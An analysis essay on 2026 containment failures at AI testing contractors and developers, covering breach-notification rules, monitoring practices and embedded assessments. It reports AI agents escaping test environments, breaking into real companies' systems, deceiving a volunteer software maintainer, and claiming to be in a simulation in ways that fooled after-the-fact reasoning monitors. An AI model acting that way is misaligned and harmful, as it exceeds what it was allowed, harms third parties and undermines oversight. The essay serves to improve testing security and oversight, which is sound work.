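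Anthropic then asks contractors to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously during the test, using software configured with the scope of the exercise. Monitoring the reasoning alone is not enough. When Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too treated the model's statements that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour.

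Someone also has to decide in advance what will end a test. The seven Claude runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which is too long to expect a researcher to watch. Anthropic's rules require the monitor to alert a person and end the exercise when a run goes out of scope. Contractors should also stop related runs, as AISI did, because one agent may have left behind something that another can use. They then have to clean up. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left there.

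These practices are sensible, but they are one developer's rules and apply in full only to cyber-related tests, so an alignment evaluation like Trajectory Labs' might fall outside them. No public evidence shows that anyone independent checks whether contractors follow the rules. A contractor's SOC 2 report may not include any controls on models under test.

### Whether cyber tests should run online

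Irregular defends controlled internet access as critical for some tests because real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic. AISI gave a similar reason for its own choice. If a model does badly offline only because it can't look something up or download a tool, the developer may conclude that the model is safer than it is and release it with too little protection.

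Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers said AISI should never have given the models open internet access, particularly after OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI disclosed that incident four days before AISI's test began. Others objected to calling the models "rogue", arguing that testers who tell a model to hack something should not be surprised when it hacks real systems to reach its goal.

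The second group has a point about the headlines, but its argument strengthens the case for tighter control. If the instructions predictably lead a model to break into real systems, the tester has less excuse for leaving those systems within reach. The argument also fits Irregular's tests better than AISI's, because deceiving a volunteer who maintains free software is very different from attacking the simulated networks named in AISI's prompt.

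The testers and developers now disagree less than this debate suggests. AISI will require staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. Anthropic has its contractors test offline by default and will consider exceptions for pre-release models, depending on whether it and the contractor can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Irregular still wants some tests run online but has promised a white paper on how to run them securely, and OpenAI plans to contribute to it.

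This seems the right compromise, though many tests probably need less access than AISI allowed. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, but a contractor can often provide those from a local copy or a short list of approved sites. A simulated company can also have simulated web pages for the model to search. Tests of whether a model can research a real target or adapt to a changing network are harder to isolate, because a copy may be too tidy to give a realistic result. For those, a contractor could let the model read from the internet but block it from creating accounts, sending messages or uploading files. Some websites could still act on a request that looks like ordinary reading.

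Online tests can also produce misleading scores. A model that breaks into a poorly protected real website has not shown that it could defeat the simulated company's defences. A model that finds credentials left by an earlier agent has had help that the next model may not get. Open internet access may therefore make a test more realistic but its results harder to compare.

Taking tests offline reduces the risk but does not remove it. The Hugging Face incident began in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, but OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which a check for open connections would not have found.

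## Breach notification rules and the record of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the failures of 2026 comes from voluntary company announcements. Europe and California already had incident-reporting rules, but the AI-specific ones apply to developers, not testing contractors. California's AI rule also covers only harm far worse than a stolen key or a break-in at one company.

### The deadlines

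| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Does a contractor's breach trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes for stolen weights; unclear for a stolen API key |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Only if it leads to very serious harm |
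| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Only if it leads to very serious harm |
| EU data protection law | Whoever decides how the data is used | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | 72 hours to the regulator | Yes, if it involves personal data |

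The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets four deadlines for the first report of an incident. A developer has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

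These deadlines can apply to a contractor's test, because the Code covers a model's whole life and counts use by "other actors" as use of the model. If someone stole weights from a contractor, the developer would have five days to report it. The Code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, but does not specify whether an API key is such an asset. A stolen transcript fits the definition even less well.

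The Code gives cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the break-ins during Irregular's tests may have qualified. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so any report would have been due on 29 July. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's mentions a report to the AI Office. The companies may have filed reports privately, or decided that the breaches were not serious enough to report, since the Code does not define "serious" in this context.

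Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whether or not they signed the Code. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on a different reporting duty, for high-risk AI systems, does not cover Article 55, so the Code remains the main source of specific deadlines. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic published its account three days before that date and OpenAI two days after. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which gives developers one less reason to keep quiet.

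### The state laws' high threshold

California's SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". New York's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that such an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. Governor Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, and it aligned some key definitions with California's, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

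The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. In the New York text it covers four situations:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
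- a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The theft of METR's key would have fallen well short of this definition. Even the theft of model weights would qualify only if someone was hurt as a result. The deception in the UK AI Security Institute's test would not qualify either, because the agent deceived a volunteer software maintainer rather than its own developer. A leaked transcript containing instructions for a weapon would become reportable only after someone had used it to cause a catastrophe.

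OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of California's law. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI called it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the laws in California, New York or Illinois. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger California's law. If Snow's reading is right, a contractor could have repeated serious containment failures that California's law does not require anyone to report.

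New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for an incident. The developer could use this right to blame its testing contractor, but would still have to report the incident.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the only rule in the table that can bind a contractor directly. If a contractor handles users' conversations on a developer's behalf and loses them, it must tell the developer without undue delay. The developer has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the contractor decides how and why to use the data, it must make that report itself. California has a comparable rule for certain kinds of personal data, with a 30-day limit for telling the people affected.

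A break-in during a test can also oblige the victim to report it, so prompt notice matters to victims for legal as well as practical reasons. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and a company that is unaware of an intrusion cannot start preparing its report until someone tells it. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database of one company's live data, which may have included personal data. If Anthropic reached that company on 27 July and the GDPR applied, the company's 72 hours to report the breach ran out on 30 July, the day Anthropic published.

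Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws* includes an even faster rule, which requires makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are exploiting. Testing contractors seldom sell such products, so the rule is more likely to apply to the companies whose software they find flaws in.

### Who learned what, and when

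| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outsiders' systems | Nobody until August |
| March | A thief takes METR's API key | METR, about three weeks later; then the developer, on an unstated date |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | Nobody until July |
| Early May | Hackers search METR's public systems | METR, from a tip |
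| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Nobody until July, apparently |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | The public |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops its cyber tests | Anthropic's staff |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic's staff |
| 27 July | Anthropic sends its notices | Irregular and at least two of the three affected organisations |
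| 28 July | AISI detects its agents' activity, which began on 25 July | AISI's staff |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies other developers | Google and Meta |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes | The public |
| 3 August | AISI notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes on both cases | The public |
| 31 August | METR publishes | The public |
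| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident | The public |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's case, which Google confirms | The public |

The accounts conflict in a few places. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents at Irregular to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest ones to April. The May date comes from Google's confirmation about Gemini, and the article seems to have applied it to all four developers. Anthropic is the better source for its own models, so April is probably right for Claude and May for Gemini. The January incident came before both, but Anthropic had not yet found it in July.

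Constantin also writes that Irregular told all four developers about the breaches, but Anthropic found the incidents in its case and notified Irregular. Anthropic's post is inconsistent about whether all the victims were notified. Anthropic first writes that it notified all three organisations on 27 July, then that it had reached only two and was still trying to contact the third.

### The longest delays

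Some sources give only a month, so several of the intervals below are ranges.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Notice to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earliest April incident | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, January incident | About 7 months | Not given | About a month after detection |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Not given | 2 days after Irregular heard from Anthropic | 6 days |
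| Google, at Irregular | 57 to 87 days | 4 days at most | 49 to 53 days |
| OpenAI, at AISI | 3 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| METR, March | About 3 weeks | Not given | 4 to 5½ months after detection |
| METR, May | Not given | Not given | Nearly 4 months after the attack |

The Google row assumes that Irregular recognised the problem on 27 July, when it heard from Anthropic, and told Google by the end of the month. The March row assumes that METR noticed the theft soon after the thief's three weeks of use ended.

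The longest single delay was the roughly seven months before Anthropic found the January incident. Detection was also the slowest stage for Anthropic's April incident and for Google's case. Publication was the slowest stage at METR. Notice took less than a week in every case where the relevant dates are known.

Every deadline in the laws and the Code starts when someone learns of an incident, so shorter deadlines would not have reduced the longest delays at Irregular. A rule requiring contractors to check for outside connections during a test would have helped much more.

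The Code creates another gap by starting the reporting deadline only when the developer learns of an incident. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, but OpenAI did not hear about it until 3 August. If OpenAI's part had been serious enough to report, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 8 August, 11 days after the detection. AISI had good reason to take some time, because its staff had many runs to review and most of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's model. It could still have sent OpenAI a short warning on the first day and the details later. AISI told GitHub before publishing, and GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

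METR's delay in publishing is easier to defend, since no outsider was in obvious danger and METR needed to repair its systems first. METR described its security measures as of 30 July, a month before the post appeared. But METR suspected that the March thief was looking for new AI websites with keys behind them. Other small organisations were probably running similar sites, and a warning in April could have helped them.

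### One fault, several clients

A contractor owes each client what their agreement requires. Irregular's experience shows why these agreements need to cover a fault that affects several clients at once.

On 27 July, Irregular learned from one client that its test environment had an open internet connection. At least three other developers' models had encountered the same problem. Those developers needed to know quickly so they could stop any similar tests, search their transcripts and help find the victims. But some of Irregular's information was about Anthropic's models, including an unreleased one, and was presumably confidential.

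The solution is to disclose the fault without disclosing client information. An open connection is a fact about Irregular's own systems, so Irregular should be free to tell everyone who used them. In a first notice, Irregular can identify the faulty test and the dates and ask the client to check its own runs, without naming another client or model or including a transcript. A recipient might guess who else was involved, since few companies build such models, but that would do much less harm than another break-in.

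All the affected clients should get this notice at the same time. Otherwise, one may still be running tests in the faulty environment while another is preparing its announcement. Irregular told OpenAI fairly quickly, within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It has said only that it notified the others in "late July", so it is unclear whether it treated them equally.

Developers have a similar duty to their contractors. Anthropic found the first signs of internet access on 23 July and stopped its own cyber tests that day, but it did not notify Irregular until 27 July, after a weekend. In the meantime, Irregular could have continued testing other developers' models with the same fault. There is no public evidence of a break-in during that period, but a one-line message on 23 July asking Irregular to check its connections would have removed the risk.

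Agreements should also specify who notifies the victims. Irregular says that models from several customers targeted the same real domain. Its owner could have received a separate notice from each developer, or none if each assumed that another had sent one. The contractor is usually best placed to notify the owner first because it can see every client's runs.

The database exposed in METR's May incident contained some outputs that METR classes as sensitive, possibly from more than one developer's models. In its account, METR does not mention notifying those developers separately, although it may have done so. A contractor that stores several clients' results together needs a record of where each client's data is kept so that it knows whom to warn after a breach.

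### Confidentiality against early warning

Irregular delayed its own report until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Most clients would want this from a contractor, but it meant that the public first heard about what looked like separate breakouts at different companies, when the cause was largely one fault at one supplier. Constantin points out that the first account is about what models can do, while the second is about managing suppliers. California's hearing took place more than five weeks before Google's case became public.

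A fixed publication date, like the one security researchers use for software flaws, would give each client time to prepare without letting the slowest one hold up publication. The contractor could leave out the names of clients that had not yet commented publicly. It should warn victims and other clients much sooner, and no client should be able to delay those warnings.

The agreement should also let the contractor report incidents to the authorities. California and New York must both accept reports from members of the public, and they exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which reduces the risk to a developer's secrets. Developers that signed the EU Code have promised to help third parties report serious incidents to the developer or to the AI Office. None of these provisions clearly overrides a contractor's confidentiality agreement, so a cautious contractor might still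 wait for permission before reporting.

Irregular wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as transcripts. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing "in the coming weeks", including clearer processes for incident notification and escalation. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. In the announcement, OpenAI did not set a deadline for a contractor's first notice or explain whether a contractor that finds a fault while testing an OpenAI model may warn OpenAI's competitors. The question of warning competitors is probably more urgent than the deadline, because the known notices already took less than a week.

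## Whether small firms are the weak point, and testing on developers' premises

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had serious failures in 2026, as did small testing contractors with far fewer resources. Thieves took a key from a METR researcher's server, and one mistake in Irregular's test environment let models from four developers reach the real internet. Because the larger organisations failed too, these incidents don't clearly show that small firms are the weak point. If small firms are the problem, developers have good reason to send them less material or to bring testers into their own offices. Otherwise, these measures could reduce testers' independence somewhat and add little security.

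### The case against small contractors

Security work does not shrink in proportion to a firm's size. A contractor with 30 staff still needs people to review accounts, install patches, check suppliers and respond to alerts at night. METR and Apollo Research both tested developers' models for some time before either had a dedicated security employee. After its two incidents, METR bought more help from its consultants, Calif, and began regularly reviewing how someone might attack its systems. Consultants can supply expertise that a small team lacks, but they are less likely than employees to notice something odd in a staff member's daily work.

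A contractor can also be a more attractive target than its size suggests. METR, for example, has worked with five developers, partners with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A thief who got past its information barriers might learn several rival companies' secrets.

Research habits add to the risk. Researchers often build a tool quickly, use it for a week and move on, and METR deliberately keeps security friction low for work on public models. With AI coding tools, a small team can now produce far more software than it has time to check. The application that exposed METR's key in March was one example.

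A supplier's mistake can affect all its customers. A fault in OpenAI's own test environment mainly affects tests of OpenAI's models, while Irregular's open connection affected four developers' tests.

### The case for them

Testing contractors seldom hold model weights, so a thief who breaks into a contractor's systems usually cannot steal the model. The worst possible theft would still be from a developer, whose servers hold the weights, the training methods and often millions of users' conversations.

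Developers' own tests can also go badly wrong. OpenAI did not realise at the time that its models were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). AISI took up to three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions. In the Irregular case, Anthropic could have checked the internet connection itself.

Size does not explain why Irregular's fault spread so widely. Mercor, the training data supplier, was worth $10 billion, and its breach also affected several developers. Both companies served several large customers. A bigger supplier with the same customers might make fewer mistakes, but they would spread just as far.

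Small contractors may also disclose more, but most of the evidence for this comes from METR, and openness seems to depend more on the organisation than on its size. Irregular waited for its customers to comment first, while Anthropic and OpenAI published fairly detailed accounts of their own failures.

Small size probably matters most where a contractor needs two people to check each other, or someone on duty at all hours. It is a much weaker explanation for a missing network check or a badly written prompt, because large organisations also made these mistakes in 2026.

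### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The natural way to settle the argument would be to compare how often contractors and developers have incidents. For each group, this requires the number of known incidents, the number of tests and the share of incidents that become public:

incident rate = known incidents ÷ (tests × share made public)

Suppose contractors had three known incidents in 100 tests and developers had three in 1,000. The contractors' known incident rate would be ten times higher. But if contractors disclosed every incident and developers disclosed only one in ten, the true rate would be 3% for both.

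The only figure available is an incomplete count of known incidents. SecureBio says it has performed "several" pre-release biosecurity assessments. METR publishes more about its engagements, but they are hard to count consistently. Its Frontier Risk Report covered four developers, so it could count as one engagement or four. Engagements also vary in size, from document reviews with no runs to cyber engagements that may include thousands.

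The share of incidents made public is even harder to estimate because some incidents go unnoticed. A simple count would also give the theft of METR's key to public models the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers could fix part of this by confidentially reporting their testing engagements, the credentials they issue and any incidents to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could publish the totals. The totals would not include undetected breaches, but outsiders would know how much testing takes place.

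### What better security costs

METR's public accounts of its security do not include the cost of its audit or security staff. As a rough guide, a small American company can expect to spend tens of thousands of dollars preparing for and completing a SOC 2 audit, and an experienced security engineer may cost $300,000 a year or more. A contractor that employed two security specialists and paid for an annual audit might therefore spend around $700,000 a year, which is not much more than the value of the credits the thief used with METR's key in three weeks.

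METR can afford the security spending above. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. One year of the spending would be about 1% of that, although donors may spread their payments over several years. Irregular has raised $80 million. A biology nonprofit with ten staff would find it harder, since two security hires would make up a sixth of its enlarged team.

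Hiring is an obstacle as well as money. METR had still not hired its planned full-time security engineer when it described its incidents two weeks after the funding announcement. Good candidates can also work for the developers, which can usually pay more.

Developers have an interest in contractors' security and could help pay for it, but METR refuses their money. A developer that could withdraw a subsidy would also have influence over the findings. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Security costs would be a sensible place to start, because a common fund could pay for them regardless of the test results and without access to them.

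### Testing inside the developer's systems

The main alternative to sending material to a contractor is an embedded assessment, in which the tester works inside the developer's systems. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent an employee to do similar work on OpenAI's monitoring, also over three weeks. METR described that work in October.

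In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues argue that testing on developers' premises can give testers deeper access with stronger security. In a remote test, the developer has to expose credentials over the internet, and the results accumulate on the contractor's computers. On its own premises, the developer can provide the laptop and the room, log what the tester opens, and prevent files from leaving.

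Other industries already work this way. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable office, workstations and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts may examine a company's source code on the company's own secured computers at its lawyers' offices. The experts cannot remove copies, and the lawyers log every inspection.

Embedding would have prevented only some of the failures of 2026. If private models' transcripts had stayed with their developers, METR's exposed database would not have contained them. But the March theft could have happened anyway, because the key was for public models. Moving Irregular's tests onto developers' systems would have made the developers responsible for containment, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a developer's own test environment.

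Another risk of embedding is that testers learn things they were not sent to learn. They may overhear a conversation or see an unrelated project on a screen, and employees tend to say more over lunch than in a formal interview.

Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping testers physically away from unrelated work, vetting them and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an embedded tester might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival. But a waiting period only restricts individuals, and METR works for Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, so it would be wise to send different people to each company and keep them from discussing what they saw.

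Staffing is likely to be the biggest practical problem. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous and compare them to nuclear power, where the American regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant. If METR placed two people at each of the five developers it has worked with, it would need ten people, a third of the staff it had at the time of its 2025 audit. Charnock and colleagues accept that contractors may have to take people off pre-release tests to do this work, so models could get less scrutiny before release.

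The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless committed to embedded assessments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors.

### The terms METR has worked under

The terms of METR's work at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 fell far short of the proposal. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one Redwood employee worked at OpenAI's premises during three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

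OpenAI set the period METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked METR to add. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune reported a shorter period, starting on 7 July, probably because almost all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the last seven days.

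The investigators worked in OpenAI's building but depended on OpenAI to retrieve the evidence. At first, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, and METR checked that the final data covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The investigators could read the models' hidden reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

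METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a high-level description of the engagement's scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

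For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then decided which non-public information about itself METR could publish. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but they had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

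| Term | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI investigation | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models, hidden reasoning and non-public information about their use | About 1,300 transcripts, plus interviews | The same as employees doing similar work |
| What the developer can remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
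| When readers learn of a removal | If METR thinks it highly relevant to the conclusions | If METR thinks it important to the conclusions | If it is material to the conclusions |
| Power to stop publication | A company could leave silently before approving any information | No exit option described | None |

The silent exit is the most troubling of these terms. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers might never have known it had taken part. METR understandably offered this option to get companies to join a pilot, but it would make a regular series of reports much less reliable. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings but not hide that the assessment took place.

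### What the developer's control costs

A developer that gives evaluators company laptops as a security measure can usually read what is on them. It could see an evaluator's doubts and draft findings before the evaluator had finished, and learn which employees had raised concerns that they had not taken to their managers. If employees suspect this, they will say less, and the tester will lose one of the main benefits of working on the developer's premises.

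It would be better for the contractor to keep its notes on its own encrypted device, which stays in the building until the assessment ends. An independent lawyer acceptable to both sides could check the notes for trade secrets before the notes leave. Charnock and colleagues mention review by lawyers as one option, but if the lawyers work for the developer, the developer may still learn what the evaluator is thinking.

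Strict rules on taking data out can also limit the tools a tester uses. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR doesn't say whether it could have used a different company's model, but OpenAI would have had good reason to object to sending its unredacted transcripts to a competitor. A capable open-weight model run on site would keep the transcripts in the building and avoid relying on a model involved in the attack, although it might analyse them less well.

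Redactions are easier to defend, since some details of a monitoring system would help people evade it. But readers can't judge whether the removed material mattered. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without specific notice to readers. Both statements depend on METR's judgement of what is important.

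Amodei has proposed limiting redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Developers could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The rule is useful, but "commercially sensitive" is a broad term, because almost any serious failure could drive customers away. Requiring a stated reason for each redaction would help, as would setting an expiry date for redactions that protect an unrepaired weakness.

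Someone other than the tester can also read the full version. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A developer's own reports can be checked in the same way. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one. A reviewer with this access can work outside Anthropic's premises and still tell readers whether the missing passages change the conclusions.

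Much of a developer's influence comes through means other than redaction. METR says its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the Frontier Risk Report and smaller decisions. It challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly important, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

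METR worried that its OpenAI report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. It also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports, and its candour is a good reason to trust them. But readers can't tell how much blunter the reports would otherwise have been.

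METR still depends on developers for access, so its recent fundraising does not solve this problem. Embedding testers on developers' premises could increase that dependence, since a developer can stop inviting them back. A legal right of access would help more than further promises of editorial independence. Illinois's annual audit requirement is a step in that direction, although the developer still chooses the auditor.

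### Secure enclaves, shared infrastructure and government testing

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps its contents unreadable even to the machine's owner while a program runs. A developer could load a model into an enclave, a contractor could load its private test questions into the same one, and each would see only the agreed results. This could suit the set of test questions that SecureBio does not share.

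Enclaves are less useful for contractors' other problems. Someone still has to read a hazardous answer to judge whether it is correct, and by then it has left the enclave. An enclave does not by itself stop a model from reaching the internet, and it can't replace a conversation with the engineers who built a monitoring system. Researchers have found flaws in several enclave designs, so a developer would be unwise to rely on an enclave alone.

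Brundage and colleagues suggest a related technique, in which an AI system summarises material too sensitive for the auditor to see. The auditor would have to trust the summary. METR found that the AI agents it used at OpenAI were often unreliable, but it could check some of their work against the original transcripts, which the auditor could not do here.

Shared testing infrastructure would deal more directly with small firms' lack of security staff. Several contractors could use one facility with a full-time security team and a well-tested way of isolating models. Health researchers already use similar facilities, called trusted research environments, to analyse patients' data inside a controlled system whose operators screen whatever leaves it. If a neutral body ran the facility, contractors would get professional security without giving developers control of their notes.

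But a shared facility could repeat the problem at Irregular on a larger scale. A single mistake might affect every contractor and developer, and thieves would have a strong incentive to get in. The operator could limit the damage by giving each engagement its own network, credentials and storage, though this would reduce the savings.

Sharing software can be safer than sharing a facility because each organisation can run its own copy, so a login stolen from one does not necessarily give access to another's data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running evaluations, which others also use, including at least one government unit. A flaw in Hawk could still affect them all, as happened to the users of LiteLLM, and a small contractor would need someone to install the fix quickly.

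Governments have much larger resources and employ staff with security clearances. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. But AISI's own incident shows that moving a cyber test from a private firm to a government institute does not make it safe.

Government testers also have their own priorities. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, on national security, including weaknesses and hostile influence in adversaries' AI systems, so it may have less time for subjects such as deception, which Apollo studies. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, so they may have reasons to keep secret a finding that a nonprofit would publish. It is also easier for a developer to replace a contractor with poor security than to replace a national institute, because most countries have at most one.
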